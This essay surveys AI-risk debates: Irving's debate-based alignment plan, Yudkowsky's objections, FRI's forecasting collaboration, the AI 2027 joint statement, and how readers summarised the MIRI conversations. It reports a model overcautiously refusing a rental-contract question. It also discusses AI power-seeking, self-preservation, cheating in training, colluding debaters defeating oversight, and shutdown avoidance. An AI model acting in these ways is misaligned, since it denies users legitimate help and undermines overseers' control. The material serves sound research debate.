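*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, called debate a promising way to solve part of the alignment problem. It set several conditions: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores the possible behaviours well enough. Together with debate, these would solve outer alignment, meaning that training rewards what people actually want. Whether the AI then adopts that aim as its own is a separate question, usually called inner alignment.

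### Why Irving expects a break at the human level

Irving is closer to Yudkowsky on how dangerous AI would behave than Ngo or Shah was in 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that the basic story of instrumental convergence seemed right to him. In that story, an AI with almost any large goal will find it useful to gain power and preserve itself. Irving, who had spent years training models, regarded this as little more than a description of planning, since a planner picks intermediate goals that serve its final one and corrects its course along the way. Companies are working hard to train models to do this. This reasoning covers most of the 2021 argument about powerful search.

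Irving also rejected a reason for optimism that his interviewer, Tom Reed, attributed to Shah. The argument was that developers will mostly train AI on tasks that last a week or at most a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be worthwhile, so AI will not learn to attempt it. Irving objected that a long plan can be made up of short tasks. A three-year plan might consist of an outline that takes a week to write, followed by about 150 week-long tasks. An AI that can do each task and correct its errors may be able to carry out the whole plan, though Irving allowed that people might be lucky and it cannot.

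Developers have seen models cheat on tasks but have not seen any try to take over the world. Irving did not find the lack of takeover attempts very comforting, because those models were not capable of one. He saw no strong argument that a model that cheats in small ways would become good once it could do something much larger.

Irving's main disagreement with the AI companies is about generalisation. He and Amodei sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI around 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving expected a "phase shift" between human level and superintelligence, and nobody has data from beyond it. People can still judge much of what today's models do, so these models' fairly good behaviour is only weak evidence of how models will behave when people cannot understand their work.

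Irving's favourite example was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022 that mainly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horrible racist poems. This is a small, real case of what Shah and Yudkowsky had argued about, in which a model gains an ability but its good behaviour does not extend to it. Reed suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving partly agreed, but mentioned that Claude Fable had recently refused a mundane question about his rental contract, apparently mistaking it for a cyberattack. The refusal shows that models still generalise unreliably, but because it was overcautious, it does not show that they generalise in a dangerous direction.

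How long people can judge AI unaided depends partly on how quickly it passes the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. In 2021 Tallinn had argued that AI passes through the human range slowly, because board game programs took decades to do so. Both can be right, because Tallinn's range included weak amateurs. The professional range is probably more relevant to oversight, because companies would presumably ask experts to judge their most advanced models.

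### Irving's case for Resolution

Irving summarised the leading companies' plans as a mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring. Character training tries to give a model good dispositions, so that it supervises its successors well. This means weaker models have to guide stronger ones. Irving said the plan would probably work if developers could instead start with a perfectly aligned superintelligence and have it supervise its own earlier versions. He thought that the mixture might succeed but that nobody had a strong argument that it would.

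He described Resolution's approach as trying to "buy the future", or learn about superintelligence before it exists. The companies mostly do this by studying their most advanced models, which have not yet gone through the phase shift. Resolution plans to use mathematical models and small experiments, with each experiment designed to reproduce one obstacle that Irving expects to matter later. A researcher might model a debater mathematically as a collection of powerful but imperfect methods, then try to prove that a form of oversight works on it. Nobody can currently prove this for the oversight methods that companies use, even in a toy setting.

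If the research goes well, Resolution would show companies an obstacle, a training method that fails on it, and another that overcomes it, with a proof or an experiment for each. The companies would then try to reproduce the result in their own systems, parts of which Resolution cannot see. Irving hoped to narrow down a huge number of possible methods, but did not expect to hand over a perfectly tuned one.

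Resolution's founders came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to automate much of their research. They expect theory to help them decide which automated results deserve attention.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Irving's scheme needs each AI to keep trying to expose the other. The simplest of Yudkowsky's earlier objections to this kind of plan, from his 2022 list, is that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can reason about one another well enough to cooperate. Rewarding each debater for winning discourages cooperation during training, but it doesn't guarantee that AIs that care about something other than winning will keep competing. A proof that honesty wins the game would not settle the matter either, because it would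 have to assume that both AIs are trying to win.

Yudkowsky's other technical objection is that training an AI on a goal does not reliably give it that goal. In terms of the safety case that Hilton and colleagues sketched, debate might solve outer alignment and leave inner alignment unsolved. This does not refute them, because they claimed that debate solves only part of the problem. Whether obfuscated arguments can be solved may be a crux for Irving, who has worked on the problem for years, but a solution would probably not change Yudkowsky's mind by itself.

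The opening belief about institutions also raises the question of whether Resolution can finish in time. In August 2025 Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two. On that timeline, Resolution might still be hiring when companies need its results. Bensinger and colleagues also expected human extinction if researchers built superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods or understanding. Irving, too, believes that no current method is certain to work at that level, so the two sides agree more about the present state of the field than his raised hand suggests.

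Automation could make up some of the time, and it reopens Ngo's old crux, whether AI can help with alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky replied in 2022 that people would be unable to check the important results. Mathematics is a better case for Irving than most fields, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof no matter who wrote it. But the computer cannot check whether the proof's assumptions describe a real neural network. People would still have to judge that, and safety depends on it.

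### What has changed since 2021

Yudkowsky and Irving agree on several premises that divided the 2021 participants. Ngo doubted that arguments about powerful planners applied to systems only somewhat better than people, and Shah expected to learn much from AI that people can still control. Irving accepts the argument about planning and thinks experience with weaker models may be misleading. He also has evidence that nobody had in 2021, from models that cheat during training and sometimes deceive their users.

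The newer premise is that researchers can learn things from theory that they cannot learn from experiments on existing models. MIRI had also relied on theory, and Ngo criticised its work in 2022 for studying ideal reasoners too far removed from real systems. Irving wants to analyse particular training methods instead. The history of Barnes's experiments supports his approach, because they revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments before anyone modelled it mathematically, although the debaters were people and the judge could learn the right answer afterwards.

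In *3rd discussion*, Ngo summarized his 2021 objection that Yudkowsky's abstractions predicted dramatic jumps, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare. The objection also applies to Irving, whose phase shift is another abstraction that predicts a jump. If the transition is long, as Ngo expected, companies can learn much of what they need from each new model, and Resolution's theory matters less. Companies will need the theory more if Irving is right, but they will have fewer chances to test it before they depend on it.

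## Structured collaborations between opposed forecasters

When Yudkowsky and Irving raised their hands, they showed how strongly they disagreed but not what evidence would bring them closer. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, tried to measure that through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents follow an agreed procedure to find out where and why they differ. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

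### Two groups and eight weeks

In FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. (Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting contests.) Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them. The 2023 study had fewer participants and gave them more time.

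FRI picked 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. FRI also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the probability above 10 percent. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

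The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

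The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. The table shows the estimates before and after the collaboration.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
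|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after GPT-4 came out, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move towards the concerned group.

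Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, because in a survey afterwards each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group had. Soares had likewise found that long discussion rarely produced agreement, but FRI recorded estimates before and after, so its evidence does not depend on memory.

### How FRI scored a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they studied for about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI then calculated how likely their answers implied a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

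Each question received two scores. The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. The value of discrimination measures how much closer the answer is likely to bring two people's views of that risk. Both weight each answer by its probability, so a question about a shocking event scores low if nobody expects the event to happen.

In FRI's analysis, the best question for bringing sceptics and concerned participants closer together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together.

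| METR's finding | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| Models can do all three | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| They cannot | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

The last column uses a logarithmic measure, because FRI thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. For two estimates *p* and *q*, the disagreement is (*q* − *p*) times the natural logarithm of the odds of *q* divided by the odds of *p*. Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. FRI combined these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22 percent. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92, or about 1.07. FRI's exact figure for the reduction from 1.13 is 5.35 percent. In percentage points, the gap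 shrinks by about one point out of 22.7.

If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react, so they would disagree more than before. Their views converge on average only because they expect METR not to find those abilities, and that result would reassure Yael. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to the discovery, raising their estimate of the risk tenfold to 1 percent, but saw only a 1 percent chance that METR would make it.

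In principle, the answer to a single question could narrow a disagreement far more. FRI gave the example of two hypothetical forecasters, Alice, who puts the risk at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think catastrophe is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives that growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Once they know whether the growth happened, they will almost agree. The real participants disagreed both about what would happen and about what it would imply for the risk, so no single answer could bring them as close to agreement.

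### Whose change of mind would count

The question most likely to push the groups apart was about researchers whose debates had been published. It asked whether at least three of Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic, Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they could not convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them later.

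The sceptics cared more about their own peers' views. The most informative question for them was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5 percent or more by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that participants were treating a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, not simply planning to copy them. Even so, a published debate that changed Christiano's or Soares's mind would apparently not have swayed most of these sceptics.

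Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk if American growth averaged at least 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it. World growth above 15 percent in some year by 2070 mattered more to the concerned group, who gave it a 43 percent chance, while the sceptics gave it 2 percent. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that it would show that dangerous AI was close. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent hours debating whether growth would accelerate before AGI, but resolving that question would not have shown these participants how safe they were.

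### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at thinking in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives the median for each period.

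| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The columns do not add up because each figure is a separate median.)

The sceptics therefore expected much of the same trouble, but later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to improve slowly and businesses to be slow to adopt AI. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, and thought that killing everyone would be hard even for an AI with that goal. This difficulty explains only part of the gap between the groups, because the sceptics still put the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent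 of humanity before 2100 at 1 percent, while the concerned group put it at 32 percent.

The forecasters' agreement about the next thousand years is weaker than it looks. It covers a loose collection of outcomes, and nobody has shown that people can forecast centuries ahead. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years.

### How reliable the estimates are

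None of the deadlines has passed. The deadline for the growth question is 2070 and the others are about 2030, although some events could happen sooner. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. An early solution would not resolve much of the disagreement, because the median concerned participant expected to move their forecast only to 20 percent after such an event, and the median sceptic to 0.12 percent.

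In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2035, and the specialists predicted 2030. AI won gold in 2025, so both groups' dates were too late, though the specialists were closer. This one early result is weak evidence of which group is right about 2100.

A more basic problem is that people may not know how they would react to future events. The concerned group spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first, and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if this happened. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, their median fell to 17 percent, below their original estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their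 estimates during the project because politicians had started to take the risk seriously.

With only 22 participants, FRI could not reliably rank most of the questions. It also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the medians do not represent AI researchers or forecasters in general. Participants appear under invented names, and the concerned group included generalists as well as safety researchers. The study is good evidence that careful people can understand each other and still disagree, but weaker evidence about what divides the senior researchers who took part in the published debates.

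### The joint statement of 2025

Two teams later tried to negotiate a shared text instead of scoring questions. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet had. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor devoted part of a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, to explaining why a middle ground was hard to find.

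In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for short-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a statement, and the two teams rewrote it until they could all accept it. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

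The statement has 11 points, and several of its forecasts depend on strong AGI. The statement defines this as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do nearly everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the main forecasts and where the two sides differ on them.

| Both sides agree | Kapoor and Narayanan add | The *AI 2027* authors add |
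|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI | It should follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies | It may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Their own view would then have failed | It is more likely than not |
| AI may match experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | High scores do not mean AI can do the job | Some scores show how close AI is to automating AI research |
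| AI may still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029 | Fixing such failures will probably take much longer than ten years | They will probably be gone within ten years |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Other ways of controlling AI will help | Other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman |

They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that current systems should not control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They generally welcomed wider use of AI, but thought secret, rapid improvement in its abilities could be catastrophic. Some of this agreement follows from shared uncertainty, because someone who expects slow progress but might be wrong has good reason to want companies to report what their models can do.

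The remaining disagreement is about what limits AI progress. *AI 2027* predicts that once AI can do all of AI research, it will improve rapidly inside the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because developing it requires experience in the real world, which takes time. Whether strong AGI arrives within a decade is probably close to a double crux, and it resembles the growth question that Alice and Bob disagreed about. Both sides agree about what the arrival of strong AGI would mean but disagree about how likely it is. Unfortunately, its arrival would give no advance warning.

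Earlier events may not show which side is right either. Both sides thought AI might master the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by 2027 or 2028, so a high score would fit either view. They also all expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. If that turns out to be too cautious, they will all have made the same mistake, which comparing their forecasts could not have revealed.

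A reader of the statement in *Asterisk* magazine's newsletter proposed a harder case, in which AI does 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research by 2027 but people still supply the new ideas, and asked whether that would still be normal. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly, research would run about three times as fast, and either side could claim it had expected that. The two sides wrote that they were working together on measures that would distinguish their two futures in advance. One candidate is the delay between an AI passing a test of some skill and companies trusting it to do the corresponding job unsupervised. Kapoor and Narayanan should expect that delay to remain long even as AI takes over more of the research, while *AI 2027* implies that it should shrink.

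## How readers summarised, mapped and used the transcripts

The joint statement of 2025 summarised two teams' positions in 11 points, but the 2021 conversations were published without a summary of that kind. LessWrong counted 198,846 words in the logs, or about 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. One reader needed an hour to absorb the first 90 minutes of chat between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts, released the conversations as audio, and listeners then offered about $230 to anyone who would give each speaker a different voice.

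In March 2022 a reader asked whether anybody was planning to invest heavily in summaries. Bensinger answered that he had written only an "extremely cursory" one and did not plan to write another, but was keen for others to try. He preferred deep but partial responses to complete but shallow ones. He hoped people would focus on their own views: what they had taken away, what they objected to, and which parts had changed their minds a lot or a little.

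### Rearranging and retelling

Kaj Sotala's summary of the 2008 debate rearranges the posts by topic. A reader can find both men's views on a subject in one place, but can't easily see which objection led either of them to rephrase a claim.

Scott Alexander turned the 2021 debates into essays. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on takeoff speed, he replaced some of the speakers' examples with his own. To explain why Christiano was not worried by the gap between chimpanzees and humans, he imagined a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it does, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions. Such a jump can happen only if the chief executive was strangely uninterested in profit, just as evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology. The example is faithful to Christiano's argument and easier to remember than the original.

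Alexander had more trouble with Yudkowsky's nuclear chain reaction, because he could not see what in AI corresponded to the decay of neutrons. He instead imagined that Elon Musk becomes immortal, replaces his brain with an equivalent computer, and studies how to improve it. Musk's second breakthrough might take longer than his first because he has already made the easiest one, or less time because he is now slightly smarter. The example clearly illustrates the question of returns to self-improvement, but it leaves out the threshold Yudkowsky was describing, since Alexander's Musk probably reaches superintelligence eventually either way.

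Alexander also wrote that the olympiad bet was about whether AI would win "before 2025", but the bet included the 2025 contest, where AI won gold. A reader who knew the bet only from the essay would have thought Yudkowsky had lost.

In January 2022, Alexander and Shah covered the first Ngo log within a week of each other, for different readers. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, *Practically-a-book review* (2022), begins with how AI safety grew from the hobby of a few eccentrics into a well-funded field while Yudkowsky kept insisting that its plans would fail. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) begins with four numbered steps of Yudkowsky's argument. He then lists Ngo's points and Yudkowsky's answers, and gives his own opinion separately.

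Shah kept his opinion separate from his summary, so readers can use the summary without accepting his conclusions. In the opinion, he argued that a proposal can be worthwhile even if it does not solve alignment, because it may raise the level of intelligence at which a failure becomes fatal. For example, an AI that only states plans would have to devise a plan complicated enough to fool the people carrying it out. He thought such measures might well be enough until AI could perform a pivotal act. He also wished the participants had spent more time discussing whether a safe AI could improve alignment research.

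Another reader, who kept notes on the MIRI conversations on a personal wiki, found Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion of 14 September frustrating because they spent so long on how to reason and Ngo seldom stated his own opinion. The reader thought Soares had framed the issues well and should have steered the two men more firmly. The reader had also expected Ngo's written case to set out a clear argument for optimism, but finished it unsure what his argument was.

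The reader then tried to reconstruct Ngo's argument. In this version, AGI is difficult, which leaves time for narrower systems to misbehave in ways that alarm governments. The United States and China would need about as much competence to stop any other country from leading in AI as it takes to ban chemical and biological weapons, and governments have that much. They will therefore halt AI progress outside a joint project. The reconstruction is easier to follow and to attack than what Ngo wrote, but the reader admitted to reading between the lines, so refuting it may not refute Ngo. The notes cover only some of the logs, and the entry for Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed is blank.

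### A competition entry on gradual change

A student competition at UC Berkeley asked for distillations, which are shorter and clearer restatements of difficult texts. One entrant, who had discovered the MIRI conversations through Alexander's essay, wanted to write a similar piece about a later log, in which Christiano, Yudkowsky, Shah, Bensinger and others discussed how to forecast technology. The entrant called the two positions gradualism and catastrophism and compared how well each explained the history of inventions, the success of start-ups, and differences in people's abilities.

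The entrant drew on research into the history of inventions by AI Impacts, which had examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly jumped ahead by at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the ten cases do not show how common jumps are. A reader of the log put that figure at an estimated 24 percent. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 percent, because nothing in AI resembled the new physics behind nuclear weapons, researchers had already worked on it for 60 years, and a jump right at the human level is a narrower prediction than a jump at some point.

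Many of the jumps also mattered less than they seemed to. In the First World War the German army bombarded Paris with a gun that fired shells more than 40 kilometres into the air, six times the previous record, but it had little military effect. The entrant suggested that a single measure is easier to improve suddenly than usefulness is, and that the same might be true of AI benchmarks. Bensinger thought such cases were nearly irrelevant. He thought people should work out what the first AGI could do from how intelligence works, as a physicist would work out what the first atomic bomb could do from physics, and spend little time on precedents such as the first steam engine.

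Yudkowsky cited Steve Jobs as an example of how much people's abilities differ. Jobs could offer almost any salary but, by Yudkowsky's account, never found a successor with comparable taste. Yudkowsky also said he had written for years partly to find people who could take alignment further than he had, and had largely failed. He counted these cases against gradualism, under which the small differences in design between human brains should produce only small differences in achievement. Christiano replied that differences between people were a poor guide to the progress of AI. The entrant traced this disagreement to different ideas about what intelligence is, and could not take it further.

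One reader called the result much more digestible than the originals. Readers also corrected a mistake about self-improvement in the comments. One thought that an AI able to improve research by 10 percent would not cause an intelligence explosion, and gave the series 10, 11, 11.1, 11.11. Another corrected this to 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31, which grows without limit, and the first reader agreed. In the mistaken series, each gain is a tenth of the previous gain, but with a constant 10 percent improvement, each gain is a tenth of the current level.

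### One claim in several versions

Summaries of the same log can differ on what Yudkowsky conceded. On 8 September 2021, Ngo asked him about an AI that writes down plans for people to look at but does not carry them out. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety. He argued that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes little difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

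After a break in their logged discussion, Ngo turned to his planner for hypothetical situations. This time Yudkowsky conceded that such a system, if anybody could build it, would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous".

Ngo's own summary, in a shared document, covers the second case. It reports Yudkowsky as saying that the system might be slightly safer but that people will probably greatly overestimate the difference. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter covers the first case. It reports Yudkowsky's answer that a plan can still cause extinction if it serves the wrong goal and nobody understands it. Both are fair accounts of something Yudkowsky said, but Shah's leaves out his concession that the system might be slightly safer, and Ngo's leaves out how little protection he expected from human approval.

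Shah also made the claim more precise. In November 2021 he had misread it as covering every sufficiently powerful plan, but by January he wrote that the danger came from the misaligned search that produced the plan. Newsletter readers therefore got a correction missing from the original exchange.

An AI-generated summary changes the claim more. In an online bibliography's abstract of Alexander's essay, Yudkowsky argues that the line between "tool" and "agent" blurs as AIs become more sophisticated, and he worries about the accidental creation of a malevolent AI. But in the log, he argued that the danger lies in planning itself, however simple or sophisticated the planner, and he used a mindless time machine to show that it requires no malice. The abstract summarises Alexander's essay rather than the log, so the change could have come from either the essay or the AI summary. One abstract is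 little evidence about AI summaries in general, but it shows that a fluent summary can replace an unusual argument with a more familiar one.

### Yudkowsky's rules for summarisers

Yudkowsky expected most people to learn about his conversation with Ngo from summaries. After seeing some early summaries go wrong, he put a request at the top of the published log, because requests further down had not worked. He asked people to stop describing anything as his main idea. They could write, for instance, that he gave a reply or tried an argument, instead of calling it his main reply or his primary argument.

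He explained that each person he talks to is stuck on something different, so each conversation goes differently. In earlier years he had mostly needed to argue that superintelligence was possible, that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to seek power. By 2021 people close to Open Philanthropy had other objections. The length of an argument in the log therefore depends on what Ngo doubted, and may be a poor guide to how much Yudkowsky's own belief rests on it.

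He also pointed out that the replacements described what he said, while the original phrases were guesses about what he was thinking. He added that this was not necessarily his main reason for the request either.

Ngo listened carefully but still misstated Yudkowsky's view in his running summary. He wrote that Yudkowsky saw a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky objected that intellectual problems were not special. He said that learning to chip flint axes in a very general way had the same connection by default, though extra work might prevent it. When Ngo asked him to summarise Ngo's position, Yudkowsky said he was not sure he could do so without making a straw man of it.

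A summariser can follow the rules and still defeat their purpose. Shah had to choose four steps from hours of conversation and put them in order, so readers will naturally take those four as the core of Yudkowsky's case, even though Shah never called any of the arguments the main one. Reporting every reply in turn would avoid this, but the summary would be nearly as long as the log.

It is better to say who considers a point most important. Shah called the question about alignment research a major crux and said it was behind one of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. The wiki reader picked out two questions: whether AI that is not yet frightening could end the period of greatest risk, and whether people would have a long time to study such AI first. Neither choice requires guessing what convinced Yudkowsky, and both fit Bensinger's wish for summaries centred on the summariser's own view.

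Yudkowsky doubted that any short statement could convey his idea of consequentialism, which he compared to the rule that numbers can be added in any order. Some children understand the rule after seeing that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1, but others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He thought most people would have to work through exercises before they recognised consequentialism in unfamiliar systems, and he did not know which exercises to set. He said that when he refuted one design for a safe AI, people often came back with a more complicated one. He compared them to inventors of perpetual-motion machines, whose errors become harder to find as their designs grow more complicated.

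If he is right, a reader can remember every sentence of a good summary and still be unable to apply it. But this makes his view hard to test, because he can attribute disagreement to a lack of practice. Disagreement from someone who had done the exercises would be better evidence against his view, but he had not written them.

### Maps of the cruxes

A crux map records the premises and leaves out most of the conversation. The simplest kind is a list, such as Bensinger's list of questions that the 2021 participants disputed. Newcomers can learn from it what to look for, but not which answers depend on others.

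*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which Ben Cottier and Shah posted in 2019, is a diagram of hypotheses that researchers dispute, with arrows showing how one bears on another. A reader who disagrees with someone's conclusion can follow the arrows back to the first hypothesis on which they disagree. The diagram predates the 2021 logs, so it covers the arguments that researchers had made public by 2019.

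The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to turn this diagram into a quantitative model. Suppose one box represents whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Two researchers agree that disaster is 20 percent likely if it does and 80 percent likely if it does not. One thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it will, which puts the risk at 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80, or 35 percent. The other thinks the chance is 25 percent, which puts the risk at 65 percent. With the model, readers can see that the two estimates differ only because of that box.

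Real maps are much harder to fill in. If a conclusion depends on five yes-or-no premises, a full model needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations of answers. With ten premises, it needs 1,024. Modellers can simplify, but people may then disagree about the simplifications. Researchers also have to agree on what each box means, and Ngo and Yudkowsky could not agree on the meaning of "consequentialism" in several days of discussion. In 2022 MTAIR published a report with a first software version of its map, but it had made more progress on the structure than on numbers that opponents accepted.

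In a later discussion about how to review alignment research, someone proposed mapping the core cruxes again and linking every published argument about each one, but wondered whether this would only show where people's intuitions clash and not where the intuitions come from. Shah, who by then estimated that he had spent about six months of his life on such disagreements, suggested two other approaches. One was to study which kinds of reasoning tend to lead to the truth. He himself distrusted analogies as evidence and used them only to communicate ideas or suggest hypotheses. The other was for researchers to state their arguments more precisely, although he warned that many people had tried this and failed.

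### Research and changes of mind

Some readers did their own research in response to the logs. Steven Byrnes wrote *Consequentialism and Corrigibility* partly in response to Ngo and Yudkowsky's first discussion. He sketched a design for an AI that would be both capable and correctable, and asked whether anyone could show that the approach was doomed rather than just dependent on unsolved problems. One reader replied that the MIRI conversations had made them less sure what corrigibility meant, and asked him what a corrigible AI would do.

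Another researcher noticed that nobody seemed to have proved Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility conflicts with coherent choice, and sketched a short proof for one kind of corrigibility. The proof used the standard axioms under which an agent's choices amount to maximising expected utility. A critic answered that Yudkowsky meant much more by coherence than those axioms require. The proof gave people a precise argument to discuss but did not settle what Yudkowsky had meant.

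Some readers raised objections that Ngo had not made. One observed that Yudkowsky seemed to consider alignment research worth doing, although he did not think people could perform a pivotal act themselves. The reader argued that there must then be a range of ability in which an AI could do alignment research faster than people but could not yet perform a pivotal act, though the range might be so narrow that AI would pass through it almost at once. This makes Ngo's crux more precise by changing the question from whether AI can be both useful and safe to how long that period would last.

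Another reader proposed asking a future language model to continue an alignment textbook presented as Yudkowsky's work from 2067. The reader thought the text might be extremely valuable and was unlikely to be dangerous. Someone replied that people would have to prove that no request was unsafe, not just find one that was safe, and that a model able to write the textbook might already be too dangerous to run.

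At least one reader changed their mind in the comments. This reader had asked why alignment should be harder to learn than competence, since good behaviour that people reward while they can still understand an AI's answers ought to carry over just as competence does. Another commenter replied that almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence, but very few encourage alignment. The first reader concluded that an imperfect reward might work while the AI was weaker than its teachers and fail once it was stronger, as it does when people gain power over the society that raised them. Seeing no natural counterexamples, the reader moved towards the commenter's view. Shah had asked Yudkowsky much the same question and had not been satisfied with the answer.

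Alexander found two rough measurements of how readers responded to the takeoff debate. On Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition fell by about 4 percent after the debate, to 69 percent. Rafael Harth asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1, strongly on Christiano's side, to 9, strongly on Yudkowsky's, and the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander concluded in his Astral Codex Ten essay that Christiano was still ahead but Yudkowsky had gained ground. Other news could have moved the Metaculus forecast, and Harth's respondents chose to take part. But both results shifted toward Yudkowsky, and they are better evidence of the debate's effect on readers than individual comments are.

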